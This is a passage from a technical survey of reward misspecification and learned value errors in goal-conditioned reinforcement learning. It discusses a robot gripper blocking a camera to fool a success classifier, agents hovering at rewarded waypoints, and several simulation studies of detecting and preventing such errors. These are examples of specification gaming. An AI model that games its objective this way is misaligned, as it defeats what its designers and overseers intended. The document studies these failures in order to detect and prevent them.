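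A co-author replied that the disagreement comes from how one measures distance. The angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, including ones an ordinary policy never visits. Two rewards may look close while people are killing wild snakes, but be far apart by this measure because they differ on snake farms. The co-author conceded that many of the quantities the method uses are hard to estimate.

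The reply makes the mathematics consistent with the snake example but does not solve the designer's problem. The angle in the gripper example is 69 degrees only because the list of possible behaviours includes blocking. A designer who had never thought of blocking would see a classifier that agreed with human judgement on every attempt so far, and would have no reason to choose a large angle.

Another commenter expected the rule to stop training too early to be useful. In a Mario game where the agent earns points for moving right, early training also makes the agent more likely to fall into a pit. To be safe under a reward for falling into pits, training would have to stop before the agent learned to jump over the first one. Someone pointed out in reply that limiting the angle excludes rewards this opposed to the original, but called finding that limit "a pretty big question".

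Wentworth's distinction also explains how a specification can have a very low error rate in training and still produce an agent that always fails. Suppose the classifier's training distribution contains blocked views in only 0.1 per cent of images. The classifier wrongly accepts all of them and judges every other image correctly, so its error rate is 0.1 per cent. An agent trained against it blocks the camera in every run, and the error rate on the agent's own images is 100 per cent. More generally,

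error rate on the agent's states ≤ error rate on the data × largest value of (agent's frequency / data frequency),

where the largest value is over all states. In this example the ratio is 1,000, so the bound allows an error rate of 100 per cent. The formula is a standard change of weights, and the image counts are made up. More images of blocked views would help, but only if they included the particular poses the agent can find.

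The agent must also discover the flaw. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study this in language model training in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. In a simplified setting with one choice per run, they prove that reward errors on outputs the initial policy rarely produces have little effect during a limited period of training. How rare those outputs must be depends on the length of training, with the required probability falling exponentially as training gets longer. They also show that scoring a mediocre output too low can help if it starts out more likely than the best one, because the error can stop the policy from settling on it.

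That result may offer less protection for goal-conditioned agents, which practise reaching many different states. If the gripper accidentally blocks the camera while the robot is pursuing another goal, hindsight relabelling can turn that attempt into a training example for reaching the blocking pose. The agent could then learn to reach that pose long before anyone asks it to grasp something.

Shang and colleagues also tested measures of reward accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. These usually predicted a language model's final performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. A designer therefore cannot judge a specification by its error rate alone, even if errors are weighted by harm.

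### When a step towards the goal becomes the goal

Designers often reward progress to make learning faster, but this can create a goal that the agent games without doing anything strange. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study an environment with three states. The agent gets no reward in the common state, where each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Leaving takes it to an intermediate state, where it gets a reward of −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the final state, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

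With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on averages a true reward of 0.97 per step. Suppose the specified reward is correct except that it gives 5 in the intermediate state, because that state leads to the big reward. Under this specified reward, staying there gives 5 per step, while moving on averages 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward averages −1, the lowest possible in this environment.

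Marklund and colleagues prove that even slightly mixing a state's reward with its value (the rewards an optimal agent can expect afterwards) causes this failure if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The environment is vulnerable because the agent cannot visit the rewarding state often but can remain in a state with high value and little reward. They suggest that a similar failure explains why one agent in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* stayed at the top of a ladder, but their theorem covers only the three-state example.

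Such mixtures can arise even if nobody adds a reward for progress. People who compare short clips of behaviour may prefer the clip that ends in a more promising state. A standard learning method treats that preference as evidence of immediate reward. In the model that Marklund and colleagues use, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant if people compare single moves from the same state.

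In a goal-conditioned agent, the same confusion can add waypoints to the accepted set. Suppose nothing can block the camera, but the classifier accepts a gripper hovering over the object because hovering usually came just before a grasp in its training images. If the agent needs 5 steps to reach a hover and 12 to reach a grasp, the gap is 7. An agent whose runs end at the first success will stop too soon, and one that earns a reward for every step in an accepted state may hover indefinitely. Either agent's values are correct for the goal it was given, so the checks don't reveal a problem. The designer may take longer to become suspicious than with a blocked camera, because the gripper moves towards the object and early training looks like progress.

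### Comparing several specifications

If one specification has a flaw, a second one may reject the outcomes that the first wrongly accepts. Suppose a side camera has its own classifier, and the robot succeeds only if both classifiers accept. The accepted set is then A₁ ∩ A₂, the states that pass both tests. If every intended outcome passes each test, then

d(s, A₁) ≤ d(s, A₁ ∩ A₂) ≤ d(s, I).

The extra test can therefore reduce the gap or leave it unchanged, but it cannot increase it. How much it helps depends on what the tests have in common:

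| Second test | Nearest state that passes both | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | Blocking pose, 3 steps | 9 |
| Camera mounted next to the first | Pose that blocks both, 4 steps | 8 |
| Camera at the side | Pose that fools both, 9 steps | 3 |
| Sensor that detects only a real grasp | Real grasp, 12 steps | 0 |

These step counts are invented, but they show why the number of tests matters less than how the tests work. Two cameras with similar views can fail in the same pose. Even with cameras that are far apart, two classifiers can share a flaw, for example because both learned from the same labels or neither was trained on blocked views. Tests can also all leave out the same requirement. If the designer wants an undamaged cup and every test checks only the cup's position, a robot can crack the cup and still pass them all.

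Whether the robot gains by fooling a camera also depends on how the designer combines the tests. A reader of the forum post asked whether adding two approximate rewards might cancel their errors. Suppose each test contributes half the reward and a run ends when the robot passes either one. Fooling one camera in 3 steps is then worth half of 0.729, or 0.365, which is still more than the 0.282 for a real grasp. Requiring the robot to pass both tests removes this incentive unless some pose fools both. With three equally weighted tests, fooling one would be worth only 0.243, which is less than the value of the grasp.

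Each test may reject some genuine successes, and these rejections accumulate when an outcome must pass every test. If each test independently rejects 10 per cent of genuine successes, two tests together reject 19 per cent and five reject 41 per cent. The guarantee that the gap cannot grow then also fails, because the accepted set excludes some intended outcomes.

Karwowski and colleagues propose a more cautious form of training, in which the agent maximises its lowest expected reward over all rewards within a given angle of the specified one. This avoids writing several specifications by hand, but the guarantee applies only if the intended reward lies within that angle.

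Comparing specifications can also help detect gaming. An agent that can pursue each one separately has a learned distance for each. If it predicts 3 steps for the first camera's test and 12 for the sensor's, and both predictions are correct, the two tests accept different sets of states. Equal distances are weak evidence that the tests accept the same states, because the robot might block one camera in 3 steps and the other in a different 3 steps. A better check is to let the agent pursue one specification and then apply the other to the state in which it stops. This would catch the blocked camera whether or not the distances differed, unless the same pose wrongly passed both tests.

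As with the triangle inequality, a test is best at detecting over-optimisation if it wasn't used in training. A designer with three specifications could train on two and use the third only to check the results.

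## Simulation experiments on measuring and rejecting value errors

In a simulation, researchers can compare a trained agent's values with one another to find errors, then run the agent to see how much harm those errors do. Opryshko and colleagues did both in their work on Test-Time Graph Search, a route planner they add to a trained agent without changing the agent.

### How often learned distances break the triangle inequality

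The agents had trained offline on OGBench, a public benchmark that includes very large simulated mazes. One maze is for a four-legged robot, the "ant", and another for a humanoid. In the "stitch" datasets every recorded trajectory is short, so an agent has to combine several to cross the maze. The agents used three learning methods. GCIQL learns values through Bellman updates on recorded moves. HIQL learns values in a similar way but splits the policy into one part that chooses subgoals and another that chooses actions. QRL, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses a network that obeys the triangle inequality by construction.

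For each method and maze, Opryshko and colleagues drew a million random triples of states and compared the direct distance between two of the states with the sum of the two legs through the third. They then drew another million triples in which every predicted distance was below a limit τ. The results are averages over eight training runs.

| Method and maze | Violations, all triples | Average size in steps | Violations, distances below τ | Average size in steps |
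|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIQL, humanoid | 0.2% | 585.7 | 13.4% | 3.1 |
| HIQL, ant | 1.3% | 587.8 | 9.1% | 1.2 |
| GCIQL, humanoid | 0.4% | 575.6 | 8.3% | 1.2 |
| GCIQL, ant | 5.6% | 574.9 | 8.2% | 1.2 |
| QRL, humanoid | 0.7% | 0.001 | 0.3% | 0.002 |
| QRL, ant | 0.7% | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.002 |

The violation sizes are averages over only the triples that broke the rule. GCIQL's average of 574.9 steps in the ant maze falls to about 32 when taken over all its triples there. At short range, HIQL and GCIQL broke the rule more often but by much less, and Opryshko and colleagues conclude that such small violations do not distort a route made of short hops.

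The sampling rule explains part of the difference in size. Because the planner rounds short distances up to one step, two legs take at least 2 steps, while the direct distance must be below τ. τ was 12 or 24 steps in these mazes, which limits a violation to 10 or 22 steps. Compared with those limits, averages of 1.2 and 3.1 are modest but not negligible.

The rule also excludes the triples most likely to expose a false shortcut. In the earlier maze with a single false shortcut, from A to H, all four violations involve a direct distance of 5 or 6 steps. With τ = 4, the sample would include none of them, but a planner restricted to hops of under 4 steps could still use the shortcut. The small violations at short range are therefore weak evidence that short predicted distances are accurate.

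The violations of more than 500 steps are also hard to interpret, because they could come from legs that are too short or from direct distances that are too long. Converting values to distances can easily make the direct distances too long. Before converting, the planner keeps each value at least 0.001 above the lowest possible one. With γ = 0.99, a value of −99.9 converts to 687 steps, while the lowest permitted value, −99.999, converts to 1,146. An error of 0.1 on a scale of 100 can therefore add about 460 steps. This might explain why the average is so similar for both methods in both mazes, but the figures do not separate the two kinds of error.

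QRL's violations of the triangle inequality are small enough to be rounding errors, but its agents reached the goal in only 2.0 per cent of attempts in the ant maze and 0.5 per cent in the humanoid maze, against 1.4 and 4.4 per cent for HIQL. When the planner used QRL's short-range distances to choose nearby subgoals, success in the ant maze rose to 52.2 per cent, so something other than those distances caused some of the failures.

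### Planning through short hops

Test-Time Graph Search samples 4,000 recorded states as points on a map and predicts the distance between every ordered pair. It then makes long hops more expensive and searches for the cheapest route. The agent heads for the farthest point on the route that it expects to reach within T steps, where T is usually twice τ. A hop with a predicted distance of D costs D if D is below τ, and otherwise costs

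D × 1000^(D/τ).

With τ = 24, two hops of 12 steps have a total weight of 24, one hop of 24 steps has a weight of 24,000, and one hop of 48 steps has a weight of 48 million. The planner therefore takes a long hop only when it cannot find a chain of short ones.

With this penalty, the planner avoids errors in long predicted distances without detecting them. If a false shortcut looks 60 steps long and the real route takes 300, the planner will almost always find a route with a lower penalty than the shortcut. But a shortcut that looks one step long has a penalty of 1, the same as a real step.

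The planner greatly improved some agents. HIQL's success rate rose from 1.4 to 78.6 per cent in the ant maze and from 4.4 to 78.1 per cent in the humanoid maze. GCIQL's rose from 0 to 98.0 per cent in a similar maze for a simple moving point. The ant result depended heavily on the settings, though. HIQL reached 78.6 per cent with τ = 12 and T = 24, 19.0 per cent with both doubled, and 1.1 per cent with both doubled again. A separate set of runs at the middle setting gave 48 per cent, so chance also affected the result. Opryshko and colleagues chose their settings by looking at the planned routes and then running the promising candidates once, which an offline tester could not do.

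The gains are also a poor measure of how accurate the learned distances are. When the researchers replaced them with straight-line distances between body positions, which ignore walls, HIQL still reached 60.2 per cent in the ant maze and 72.6 per cent in the humanoid maze. Breaking a journey into short hops seems to account for most of the improvement.

In a medium-sized ant maze, QRL's success fell from 62.0 to 40.1 per cent when the planner took over. This contradicts Opryshko and colleagues' claim that the planner does no harm because it falls back on the agent's ordinary behaviour when conditions do not suit it.

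A stricter planner deletes long hops instead of penalising them. With HIQL in the ant maze, this cut success to 2.2 per cent, because the deletions left no route from start to goal in 99 per cent of attempts. In the humanoid maze, 84 per cent of attempts had no route and success was 14.0 per cent. These deletions were false rejections, since the planner that only penalised long hops found usable routes between the same states. The stricter planner did better on one dataset of random exploration, with 53 per cent success against 27 per cent for the penalty, but both results varied by more than 30 percentage points between training runs.

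Checks made while the agent is moving can also reduce success. In another version, the planner planned a new route whenever the agent strayed more than 2T predicted steps from its subgoal. This replanning occurred in 98 per cent of HIQL's attempts in the humanoid maze, and success fell from 78 to 33 per cent. The researchers attribute such losses to the agent switching back and forth between routes.

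To predict whether the planner will help on a new task, Opryshko and colleagues propose the hop ratio:

ρ = longest predicted hop on the route / predicted distance from start to goal.

A high ratio ρ means that the recordings contain few states between the start and the goal. In nine tasks with GCIQL, ρ was between 0.04 and 0.22 in mazes and between 0.46 and 0.62 in object-handling tasks. The planner added at least 6 percentage points in five of the six mazes and at most 2 points in the object-handling tasks. In the sixth maze, the giant humanoid maze, ρ was 0.11 but the planner added nothing, because the agent could not reliably reach even nearby subgoals. The suggested threshold of about 0.4 comes from these nine tasks, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

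The hop ratio does not reveal false shortcuts. In the eight-square maze, suppose an agent in B is heading for H and only the distance from A to H is wrong. The false route through A and the real route both consist of one-step hops. The predicted direct distance is 6 steps, so both routes have a ratio of 1/6.

### More links and worse routes

Opryshko and colleagues also ran a simpler planner that shows over-optimisation more directly. It measures straight-line distances and links each of the 4,000 states to its k nearest neighbours. HIQL then follows the shortest route.

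| Links per state, k | Humanoid maze, success | Humanoid maze, no route | Ant maze, success | Ant maze, no route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2% | 100% | 1.6% | 100% |
| 5 | 28.1% | 64% | 1.6% | 100% |
| 10 | 59.4% | 0% | 29.2% | 60% |
| 20 | 18.8% | 0% | 66.6% | 0% |
| 50 | 3.2% | 0% | 9.6% | 0% |

The map often has no route when it has few links, and it contains links through walls when it has many. Adding links can only shorten the map's shortest route or leave it unchanged. Going from 20 links to 50 in the ant maze therefore could not worsen the planner's own measure, route length, but success fell from 66.6 to 9.6 per cent.

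Straight-line distances always satisfy the triangle inequality, so a tester could check every triple of points on the map and find no violations, even while the planner sent the agent into walls. These distances come from geometry rather than training, but a learned value function that ignored walls in the same way would also pass the test.

A larger search can improve results. With learned distances and the penalty on long hops, HIQL's success rate in the ant maze rose from 29.2 per cent with 125 states on the map to 81.1 per cent with 8,000. The extra states let the planner replace long hops with short ones, whereas the extra straight-line links gave it longer hops to choose from.

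### Ensembles as error detectors

Disagreement among several networks trained on the same task can reveal an error. In 2019, Eysenbach and colleagues gave their planner a fixed limit on hop length and an ensemble, a group of value networks with the same training data but separate weights. Each network predicts a probability for every possible number of steps up to a maximum, with a final category for anything beyond it. That category lets the network represent an unreachable goal, whose correct value would otherwise be minus infinity.

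Their planner needed the ensemble to find routes through simulated houses from images, but using the longest predicted distance worked about as well as using the average. A hypothetical example suggests why. Suppose two states are 20 steps apart, the planner allows hops of up to 12 steps, and the ensemble has three networks. If one network wrongly predicts 1 step and the others are right, the average is 13.7 and the longest prediction is 20, so both methods reject the false shortcut. If two networks make this mistake, the average falls to 7.3, and only the method that uses the longest prediction rejects the shortcut. If all three make it, both methods accept the shortcut.

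Using the longest prediction also causes more false rejections. Suppose a genuine hop takes 10 steps, the limit is the same 12, and the networks' errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2. A single network would reject the hop 16 per cent of the time, the average of three networks 4 per cent, and the longest of three predictions 40 per cent. If the average and the longest prediction catch about the same number of false shortcuts, the average is the better choice.

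Disagreement between networks can reveal errors that a triangle test misses. If one network has learned the real maze and another has learned a maze with an imaginary door between A and H, both pass all 336 comparisons, but they disagree about six distances. The largest disagreement is over the distance between A and H, which is 7 steps in the real maze and 1 step through the imaginary door.

### Dead ends in the value function

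An agent that always moves to the neighbouring state with the highest value gets stuck if it reaches a local optimum. In *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, Bagatella and Martius (2023) test for local optima, which they define as states with a higher value than any other state the agent can reach in one step, but a lower value than some state farther away.

Correct goal-conditioned values provably have no local optima. A state's value is a discounted average of the values of the states that may follow the best action. An average cannot exceed the highest number in it, so at least one possible next state must be worth more, even when outcomes are random, unless the agent is already at the goal or cannot reach it.

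The imaginary door fails this test, although it passes every triangle comparison. With H as the goal, A has a value of 0.9, its only neighbour B has 0.81, and H has 1. Bagatella and Martius also give each local optimum a depth, which is the largest number of steps the agent can look ahead without finding a higher value. A has a depth of 6, since only H has a higher value and the real route there takes 7 steps. An agent that simulated 7 moves with an accurate model of the maze would find the route to H.

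The experiments covered four simulated tasks: crossing a maze, operating objects in a kitchen, pushing an object, and pressing buttons in the right order. In each, an agent first explored without goals, seeking out situations where an ensemble of models made different predictions about what would happen next. It collected 200,000 moves, or about two hours of activity. The researchers then trained value functions offline with several algorithms. Planning with a learned model usually worked better than following the policy trained alongside the same value function.

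Nobody can check every next state in a continuous environment, so the test relies on samples. It runs random actions through the learned model to get possible next states, and compares them with random recorded states. Bagatella and Martius applied the test to routes from a planner that looked 15 moves ahead, using 30 value functions per task. Failed attempts generally contained more local optima of depth at least 15 than successful ones, although the difference shrank in tasks such as pushing, which need little long-range planning.

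This supports the idea that local optima cause failures, but the comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because a trapped agent stays near the same bad state, which can then count again at every remaining step. The paper describes the estimates as noisy.

The test can also raise false alarms. If 5 per cent of actions lead to a better state, 20 random actions will miss all of them 36 per cent of the time. The test can also miss a real local optimum if the model is poor. As with the Bellman check, A may pass if the recordings contain no push against the wall.

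Bagatella and Martius used the test to explain failures and a separate method to limit the harm. Looking ahead gets the agent out of shallow local optima. For deeper ones, they connect recorded states in a map and replace each long-range value with the product of short-range values along a route. They keep only the highest-valued links, lowering the threshold just far enough to connect the start to the goal. This avoids the broken maps that a fixed cut-off produced for Opryshko's team, but the method therefore always finds a route, even to a goal the agent cannot reach. The map markedly improved success in the maze and the button task, where looking ahead was not enough, but it did not correct the value function itself.

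### Rejecting targets that cannot be reached

Some planners use a network to generate subgoals instead of taking them from recordings, and the network may generate a state that does not exist. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, using a 12-by-12 grid where an agent has to avoid lava and find a sword and a shield before it fights a monster. About 3 per cent of the generated targets were impossible, such as a picture of the grid with no agent in it. Another 5 per cent were real states that the agent could no longer reach. For example, once the agent has picked up the sword, it cannot return to a state without it, because it cannot drop anything.

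Even these low rates can spoil many plans. If 8 per cent of targets are unreachable, a random sequence of three subgoals contains at least one of them 22 per cent of the time. LEAP, one of the planners in the study, also selects from 512 candidate sequences over 10 rounds of improvement. If the agent underestimates the distance to an unreachable target, this selection will favour sequences that contain it.

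Zhao and colleagues add a second network, the evaluator, which estimates how likely the agent is to reach a target within a given number of steps. It learns through Bellman-style updates that count steps. The count is zero once the agent meets the target and infinite if the episode ends elsewhere. For a target the agent can never reach, repeated updates push the estimate towards infinity.

Ordinary hindsight relabelling would not be enough to train the evaluator, because it uses only targets that the agent reached. In the main version, half the training targets come from the same episode, a quarter come from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter are the generator's own proposals. The evaluator therefore trains on the targets that a planner might exploit, including impossible ones.

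The researchers compared the agents over 20 training runs in grids where they could calculate the true distances. Adding the evaluator helped two planners, LEAP and Skipper, choose unreachable targets less often and succeed more often on new layouts. It also made Skipper's distance estimates more accurate. A third agent, Dyna, learns from imagined moves. When it ignored imagined next states that the evaluator gave less than a 5 per cent chance of being one step away, its values moved closer to the correct ones. These results are good evidence that the evaluator detects harmful errors, at least in small grids where the agent can keep gathering experience.

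The evaluator sometimes mistakes a reachable target for an unreachable one. Zhao and colleagues measured this as an error in predicted distance rather than as a rate of false rejections. Even a low rate can make many of the rejections wrong when most targets are reachable. Suppose an evaluator catches 90 per cent of unreachable targets and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of reachable ones. Out of 1,000 targets, of which 80 are unreachable, it would reject 72 correctly and 46 by mistake. Only 0.9 per cent of the remaining targets would be unreachable, but 39 per cent of the rejections would be wrong.

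The harm from a false rejection depends on the agent. Dyna only skips one update on imagined experience, while a route planner may lose the only link to its goal. Distant targets are especially likely to be falsely rejected because the evaluator puts all distances of 16 steps or more into one category, so a reachable target 20 steps away can look the same as an impossible one.

Training on unreachable targets also leaves less time for the nearby ones that an agent uses most. The best training mixture in the sword-and-shield grid differed between agents, as Skipper did best with more targets from other episodes and LEAP with more of the generator's proposals.

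### Routes that depend on luck

A reachability check accepts a target that the agent reaches only by luck. In the teleport mazes of Bae and colleagues, where the shortest routes in learned distance succeeded about a third of the time, every exit was a real state that a recorded agent had reached. To score a hop from landmark i to landmark j, their alternative planner averages

max(0, d(k, g) − d(i, g))

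over the places k that recorded trajectories reach after j. A hop costs nothing if every continuation ends no farther from the goal than the agent was before.

Suppose an agent is 20 steps from its goal and considers a teleport with exits 5, 23 and 32 steps from the goal. The increases in distance are 0, 3 and 12, which average 5, so the hop has a cost of 5. If the goal is unreachable from one exit, the hop has an infinite cost and the planner discards it.

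This formula makes the planner too cautious. One known dead end rules out a hop even if the chance of landing there is 1 in 1,000, so the planner would prefer a safe route of any length. The method can also be too bold, because it avoids known risks but doesn't detect errors in the values. A false shortcut out of the dead end would make the distance to the goal finite, and the hop could then look acceptable.

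Bae and colleagues trained a network to predict the next five moves and placed landmarks where its predictions were most uncertain, which tends to be where the recorded paths diverge. When they placed landmarks at random instead, average success on two teleport datasets fell from 91.2 to 69.4 per cent.

The experiments then varied the number of teleports from none to four. With recordings of complete journeys, HIQL did well without teleports and worse as their number grew. With recordings of only fragments, it failed without teleports but succeeded about a third of the time with them. A tester who looked only at success rates could mistake these lucky successes for an improvement in the agent's values. The new planner kept a high success rate with both kinds of recording.

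QRL did badly in the teleport mazes even though its distances obey the triangle inequality. In a large maze for a moving point, it reached 86 per cent of goals when the data contained complete journeys and 84 per cent when it contained fragments. In the teleport maze, it reached 4 and 9 per cent. The layouts differ in other ways, so random outcomes may not explain the whole drop. Bae and colleagues also report their own planner at its best settings, which may inflate its scores of 99 and 98 per cent on the same two datasets.

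### Constraint violations as an alarm

None of these five studies uses constraint violations as a warning sign during optimisation. Opryshko and colleagues counted violations in finished value functions, and Bagatella and Martius looked for local optima along completed routes. Zhao and colleagues rejected targets during planning and learning, but based on a learned prediction rather than a constraint violation.

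An experiment could test the idea in a maze small enough for researchers to calculate every true distance. They would train value functions offline, then let a planner consider more and more links. At each stage they would record the predicted length of its chosen route, the agent's actual success and three possible warning signs:

- **Route excess:** the direct predicted distance minus the predicted length of the route. With the single false shortcut, an agent going from B to H has an excess of 6 − 2, or 4 steps.
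- **Disagreement:** the difference between several networks' predictions for each hop.
- **Local optima:** the sampling test of Bagatella and Martius, applied to each state on the route.

Route excess takes little extra computation because the hop ratio already requires the same distances. It is also a triangle test that focuses on the legs the planner has chosen, where errors are most harmful. The researchers could deliberately introduce different faults and compare the results with the theory's predictions.

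| Planted fault | Route excess | Disagreement | Local optima |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false distance, from A to H | Alarm | Alarm unless all networks share the fault | Alarm if the model knows about the wall |
| Imaginary door, with all distances consistent | No alarm | Alarm unless all networks share the fault | Alarm if the model knows about the wall |
| Long direct distances exaggerated, hops correct | False alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
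| Loose goal test, with correct values | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

The third fault matters because HIQL and GCIQL had violations of more than 500 steps, which suggests that route excess might be large for most distant goals. The researchers would therefore need to set the threshold for route excess on one group of mazes, for example so that the alarm went off in 5 per cent of runs with accurate values, and then test it on new mazes. With 100 runs with accurate values, the measured false-alarm rate would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

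To be useful, the alarm would have to go off before success began to fall, while the predicted route was still getting shorter. Stopping the planner at that point should also work better than a simpler rule, such as always stopping at a fixed number of links. A second round of experiments could penalise violations during training, to test whether the alarm stops going off even though the agent still walks into walls.

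## Simulation experiments on building the constraints into the agent

A designer can make the agent obey the constraints during training instead of checking the value function afterwards. The triangle test can then no longer be used to detect errors, but this may be worthwhile if fewer errors remain that mislead the agent. Researchers have tried networks that can only output quasimetrics, update rules based on the triangle inequality, and penalties on pairs of states that no recorded route connects. They mostly report how often the agent reaches its goal, which depends on many things besides exploitable errors.

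### Pushing states apart

Quasimetric RL (QRL), a method by Wang and colleagues, uses a network to encode each state as lists of numbers. A fixed formula called IQE (interval quasimetric embedding) then turns two encodings into a distance. For each number u in the first encoding and its counterpart v in the second, IQE takes the interval from u to v, which is empty if v is smaller. The distance depends on the total length that the intervals cover. From (0, 2) to (3, 4), for example, the intervals run from 0 to 3 and from 2 to 4, so they cover a length of 4. In the opposite direction, both intervals are empty, so the distance is 0. The intervals for two legs of a journey always cover the interval for the direct journey, so the triangle inequality holds whatever the network has learned.

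Training raises the distances between random pairs of states while keeping each recorded move from s to s′ at about one step or less:

maximise E[d(s, g)] subject to E[max(0, d(s, s′) − 1)²] ≤ ε²,

where ε is a small allowance. Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains. The shortest chain goes taut first, and its length is then the distance between the objects. They prove that, with fixed outcomes, sufficient data and a flexible enough network, the method recovers the correct distances. If every recorded move may exceed its limit by up to ε, the distances come out roughly 1 + ε times too long. With an allowance of 1 per cent, a journey of 500 steps would look like about 505, so the error stays small in proportion even at long range.

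In the eight-square maze, the imaginary door from A to H shortens six distances, which lowers the average distance between different squares from 2.64 to 2.29. The method removes the door because training pushes the average back up.

A false shortcut remains if a recording supports it. Suppose the wall gave way once in 100 recorded pushes, and the agent landed in H. That one recording caps the distance from A to H at one step, and the triangle inequality then shortens the other five distances. The 99 failed pushes have no effect, because they only require A to be within one step of itself. A camera that cannot distinguish two corridors could cause the same problem by joining recordings from both.

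In practice, the limit applies to the average over all recorded moves, which softens this effect. A move that breaks its limit by 6 steps adds 36 to the sum of squares. If ε were 0.1, training could leave such a violation uncorrected as long as the move made up fewer than one in 3,600 recordings. This would help with a rare fluke, but it could also leave the agent wrong about a rare real move, such as the only recording from D to E.

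Wang and colleagues tested QRL on a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. They divided the car's position and velocity into a 160 × 160 grid so that they could calculate the true distances. The agents learned offline from random driving and then had to reach nine states. On a scale where a planner with full knowledge scores 100, QRL scored 85.6 and ordinary Q-learning with relabelled goals scored 22.1. Q-learning with a quasimetric network scored 85.5, so the network alone could account for the improvement in control, although QRL's values looked closer to the true ones in plots.

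A perfect planner restricted to the recorded moves scored 75.9. QRL's higher score suggests that its network correctly inferred some unrecorded moves. A trained network therefore does not treat every unrecorded move as impossible, although the ideal version of the method does. The same generalisation could also produce false shortcuts.

### The triangle inequality as an update rule

Transitive RL, by Park and colleagues, is built on an update that replaces V(s, g) with the largest product V(s, w)V(w, g) over all waypoints w. A 1,000-step path needs about 10 rounds of this update in the best case, compared with 1,000 rounds of one-step updates, so errors have fewer chances to build up.

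However, a single overrated waypoint is enough to inflate the largest product, and every state is a possible waypoint. Park and colleagues therefore consider only waypoints that lie between s and g on a recorded trajectory. They also replace the maximum with an expectile, an average that gives more weight to high targets. They weight targets above the current estimate by 0.7 and those below it by 0.3, so one target of 0.9 among 99 targets of 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.51 instead of 0.9. If half the targets were 0.9, the estimate would be 0.78. Rare errors therefore have little effect on the estimate, but an error that affects many waypoints can still inflate it.

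Park and colleagues tested Transitive RL on three long tasks with very large datasets. One was a giant maze for a simulated humanoid, and the other two were puzzles in which a robot arm presses buttons. Transitive RL did far better than earlier methods based on the triangle inequality, and it matched or beat learning from recorded step counts.

| Method | Humanoid maze | Smaller puzzle | Larger puzzle |
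|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive RL | 79% | 97% | 51% |
| Same rule, waypoints from anywhere in the data | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Same rule, waypoints from a generator network | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| QRL | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Learning from recorded step counts | 79% | 47% | 37% |

In a separate test, Transitive RL also did much worse when it drew waypoints at random from the whole dataset. Exploitation of overrated waypoints could explain this, but so could the scarcity of random states on a good route between s and g. Most random waypoints would then give poor targets even if every value were correct.

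*GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) identifies two faults in Transitive RL. First, Transitive RL treats every recorded move as one the agent can choose. In the paper's example, a teleporter leads with equal probability to a state one step from the goal or to a corridor 10 steps long. With γ = 0.99, the correct value is 0.938, but Transitive RL's rule gives 0.980, as though the agent always landed in the better place. Converted to steps, the rule gives a distance of 2 instead of 6.4, and more data would not correct the error.

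The second fault is that a state and a goal on different trajectories have no recorded waypoint between them, so training never gives that pair a target. In a table, the pair would keep its initial value, while in a network its value changes only through generalisation from other pairs, which can produce false shortcuts.

GTRL, short for Grounded Transitive RL, fixes both faults by adding temporal-difference (TD) learning, which means one-step Bellman updates computed from recorded moves. Half of the goals come from anywhere in the dataset, so every kind of pair can receive a one-step target. These targets average over the outcomes of a random move. If a pair also has a waypoint, GTRL uses the larger of the one-step target and the waypoint target. It also weights relabelled goals to correct for luck, much as *USHER* does. In the teleporter example, the better landing would get a weight of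 0.96 and the worse one 1.05. GTRL computes these weights from the network's own values, so errors in those values carry over to the weights.

This reduces overestimation but does not rule it out. Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for an idealised version, that the values settle between those of the recorded behaviour and those of the luckiest route. The correct values lie in the same range, so GTRL's values could still be higher than the correct ones. Choosing the larger of two targets can also favour one that is larger only by luck.

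| Tasks | QRL | Transitive RL | GTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four mazes with random teleports | 14.2% | 32.5% | 42.2% |
| Five tasks with short recordings | 24.8% | 9.8% | 35.2% |
| Ten standard tasks with fixed outcomes | 12.2% | 55.2% | 72.7% |

GTRL's lead over Transitive RL is largest on short recordings, where most pairs share no trajectory. GTRL also leads by 17.5 points on the standard tasks, where outcomes are fixed, so luck cannot inflate a value. The missing targets therefore seem to have been the more damaging fault. Consistent with this, removing goals drawn from other trajectories lowered GTRL's score by up to 60.6 points on tasks with fixed outcomes and up to 20.1 on tasks with random ones.

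### A penalty on unconnected pairs

Goals from other trajectories cause another problem, because the data may contain no route to them. *Conservative Offline Goal-Conditioned Implicit V-Learning* (Ke, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example like the maze recordings with no step from D to E, where nothing corrects an arbitrary value. In the paper's example, the agent also has a real two-step route to its goal, but it heads for a dead end that the network happens to value as if it were the goal.

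Their method, CGCIVL, adds a penalty ηV(s, g) for random pairs of states and goals. The effect is easiest to see with a simple squared loss:

(target − V)² + ηV.

The loss is lowest at V = target − η/2, so the penalty only slightly lowers the value of a pair that has a target. If a pair has no target, nothing offsets the penalty and its value keeps falling.

The penalty also applies to pairs connected only by a route that combines pieces of several trajectories. A quasimetric network limits the damage because, if the value of each short piece is accurate, the triangle inequality keeps the value of the whole route from falling below the sum of those values.

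Ke and colleagues apply one-step updates to an unconstrained network rather than directly to the quasimetric network, because values partway through training need not obey the triangle inequality. The quasimetric network learns to copy the unconstrained network's values while also learning from the penalty. They then train the unconstrained network to bring its values closer to the quasimetric network's on random pairs. This last step makes triangle violations in the unconstrained network less likely, but a tester could still check for them.

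Both the penalty and QRL treat the absence of a recorded route as evidence that no route exists, so they can make a real but unused shortcut look long. They also treat a lucky recorded move as a genuine connection.

### Values that leak through walls

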